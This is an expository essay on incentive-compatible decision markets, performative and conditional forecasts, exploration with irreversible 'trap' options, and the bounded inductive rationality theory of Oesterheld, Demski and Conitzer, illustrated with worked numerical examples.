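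In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's current estimates are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%.

The manager could reward accuracy with the *Brier score*, which penalizes a forecast f by (f − 1)² if the project is on time and by f² if it is late. A forecaster who believes the chance is p has an expected penalty of (p − f)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f = p. The Brier score is therefore *strictly proper*, meaning that only honest reporting gets the best expected score. Suppose the manager pays each trader $1,000 times the amount by which the trader reduces the penalty. Correcting A's figure from 0.6 to 0.7 then earns this trader an expected 1,000 × 0.1² = $10 if the manager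 hires A.

If the trader reports honestly, the manager hires B. He earns nothing, because he hasn't changed B's figure and the manager voids the market for A. If he instead claims that B has only a 65% chance, the manager hires A and the trader expects to earn $10. He loses no money on his false report about B because nobody will see how B would have done. The manager gets a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

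| Trader's report for A and B | Payment if the manager always hires the favourite | Payment if she sometimes hires the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% and 80% (honest) | $0 | $10 |
| 70% and 65% | $10 | −$12.50 |

The last column uses a remedy from Chen and colleagues. The manager hires the favourite with probability 0.9 and the other developer with probability 0.1, then divides the payment by the probability of the hire she made. This multiplies payments by 10 after an unlikely hire and by about 1.1 after a likely one. The honest trader gets $100 with probability 0.1, for an expected payment of $10. If he lies about B, he still expects $10 for his forecast about A, but he expects to lose 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.65)² = $22.50 on B. He gains nothing by trying to influence the choice, because the probability of each hire cancels out of his expected payment.

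### Why every option needs a chance

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts in a decision market that always picks the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues extend this result, showing that a strictly proper rule for paying traders exists if and only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the traders report.

The main idea of the proof is to compare two traders who agree about A but disagree about B, when the manager is certain not to hire B. Any given report earns both traders the same expected payment, because they disagree only about something that won't happen. Strict honesty would require each trader to expect more from his own report than from the other's. This is impossible, because a report that pays more in expectation for one trader also does so for the other.

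A small probability of hiring the less promising developer is enough to keep forecasters honest, but it makes the payments more extreme. If the manager hires that developer once in a thousand times, she must multiply the payments by 1,000 when she does. Chen and colleagues show that her worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The manager must also be willing to go through with the unlikely hire. In the example, this possibility lowers her chance of finishing on time only from 80% to 79%, but if a policy would be disastrous, nobody should accept a 1% chance of carrying it out to get honest forecasts.

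*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that experts forecast a proxy for each option's success, so that the decision maker can pick the option that looks best instead of choosing partly at random. How well this works must depend on how closely the proxy tracks the outcome she cares about.

### What a forecaster can be paid to get right

A single forecaster can also have an incentive to mislead. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which two actions succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, his expected penalty is 0.25. If he reports 0.2 for the better action, the decision maker takes the worse one, and his expected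 penalty falls to about 0.19 because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

The forecaster was perfectly accurate about the action the decision maker took. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish *observationally correct* forecasts, which are right about the actions that have some chance of happening, from *counterfactually correct* forecasts, which are right about the actions that have no chance of happening. When the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can ensure that only counterfactually correct forecasts get the best score.

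She can still get good advice by paying the forecaster in proportion to her own utility. A forecaster who gets $100 if the project is on time wants her to hire the better developer, so he has no reason to understate B's chances. But he could report either 70% or 5% for A, since she would hire B either way. If she knows that the options differ in expected utility by at least some minimum amount, she can add a bonus for an accurate forecast of the action she takes, small enough that he can't gain by steering her to a worse one. She then takes the best action and gets an accurate forecast for it, but the forecast for the other action only has to be low enough that she doesn't choose it.

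Conditional forecasts are still useful, because an unconditional forecast may have no correct value. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents that outcome. A forecast above one half leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of one half or less leads to no distancing and many cases, so both are wrong. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" remains correct after the policy makers read it. They then impose distancing because of the predicted cases without it, so nobody tests that prediction.

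### Trying an option to find out

An agent acting alone has no forecasters to pay, but it also needs to take some options that look worse if it wants to correct its mistakes. It can do this without a special rule if it counts what it would learn from an option as part of that option's value.

Suppose an agent makes the same journey every morning. Walking is worth 6, and the agent has never tried a new bus route. Its credence is 0.3 that the bus is worth 8 and 0.7 that it is worth 3, and it would learn which from a single ride. The bus has an expected value of (0.3 × 8) + (0.7 × 3) = 4.5, which is 1.5 lower than the value of walking. If the bus turns out to be good, the agent gains 2 on every later morning. With n mornings left after the trial, the information from the ride is worth 0.3 × 2 × n = 0.6n, which exceeds 1.5 when n is at least 3. The agent should therefore try the bus if it will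 make the journey for another month, and walk if it will make it only once more.

This calculation relies on being able to go back to walking. Random exploration also tries actions that can't be undone, which is why Demski worries about the button that destroys the world. A program that picks the button at random 1% of the time has about a 99.996% chance of pressing it at least once in 1,000 choices.

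A cautious agent that wrongly believes the bus route is deadly will never try it, and so will never discover its mistake. Demski therefore expects that any proof that such agents learn well will need an assumption about traps, which are options with catastrophic results. The simplest assumption is that there are no traps and that the agent is nearly certain of this. A more ambitious result would show that only fear of traps stops an agent from exploring enough.

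He also suggests that people could supply some of the missing feedback. A person can tell an artificial agent that its expectation for an untaken option looks badly wrong, and may recognize a trap before the agent walks into it. People wouldn't want to comment on every option, so their feedback would have to focus on the worst errors. It would also be a person's belief about the option rather than an observation of its outcome.

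### Judging an agent by what it does

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) goes further and leaves the rewards of untaken options undefined. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to do well in the present round and ignores later ones.

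The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which are simple programs that name an option and a reward for taking it. The theory calls these the hypothesis's recommendation and its promise. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

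Either condition would be easy to meet alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always expecting zero, but then almost any hypothesis would predict more, and the agent would have no grounds for rejecting those whose predictions prove accurate.

In the repeated Newcomb problem, with the payoffs scaled down to fit the theory, one hypothesis is "take one box and get 10". It is right every time the agent tests it, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must eventually estimate at least 10. To avoid overestimating, the agent must also earn 10 on average, which means taking one box in nearly every round. The agent must also repeatedly test the hypothesis "take both boxes and get 11", because its predicted payoff is above 10, but each test yields only 1. The belief that taking both boxes would yield 11 could survive indefinitely as a stored counterfactual, but here each test shows it to be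 wrong.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid the reward they promise, up to the money they have. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winner receives the actual reward. The two-box hypothesis therefore loses 10 each time it wins. All hypotheses also get a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test. The allowances shrink over time, and the average loss from testing falls towards zero.

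This differs from the usual approach to learning from repeated choices, the theory of *multi-armed bandits*. That theory often measures an agent's *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by following the best of some set of strategies. Suppose option 1 always pays 0.5, while option 2 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 1 and 0 if it chooses option 2. An agent that takes option 1 for 1,000 rounds earns 500, but its regret is also 500 because option 2 would have paid 1 every time, even though the agent would get nothing if it switched.

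An agent can keep its average regret near zero here only if it randomizes in a way the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality requires such randomization, and note that minimizing regret can mean earning less. By their standard, the agent should take option 1, and the payoff of 1 that it never receives doesn't count against it.

A causal theorist will object that the theory settles Newcomb's problem in advance by leaving out what the other option would have paid. That is a fair description, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends. Their theory does show that an agent can learn to choose well, judged by its own results, without assigning a credence to any of its options or a value to the ones it rejects.

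The guarantees apply only in the long run, though, and testing can be dangerous. If a hypothesis kept predicting a high reward for pressing a harmful button, the agent would have to keep pressing the button to justify rejecting the hypothesis. The agent also ignores effects on later rounds, so a button that gave a high reward in one round and ruined every round after it would pass the test. A designer would have to remove such options before the agent started learning.
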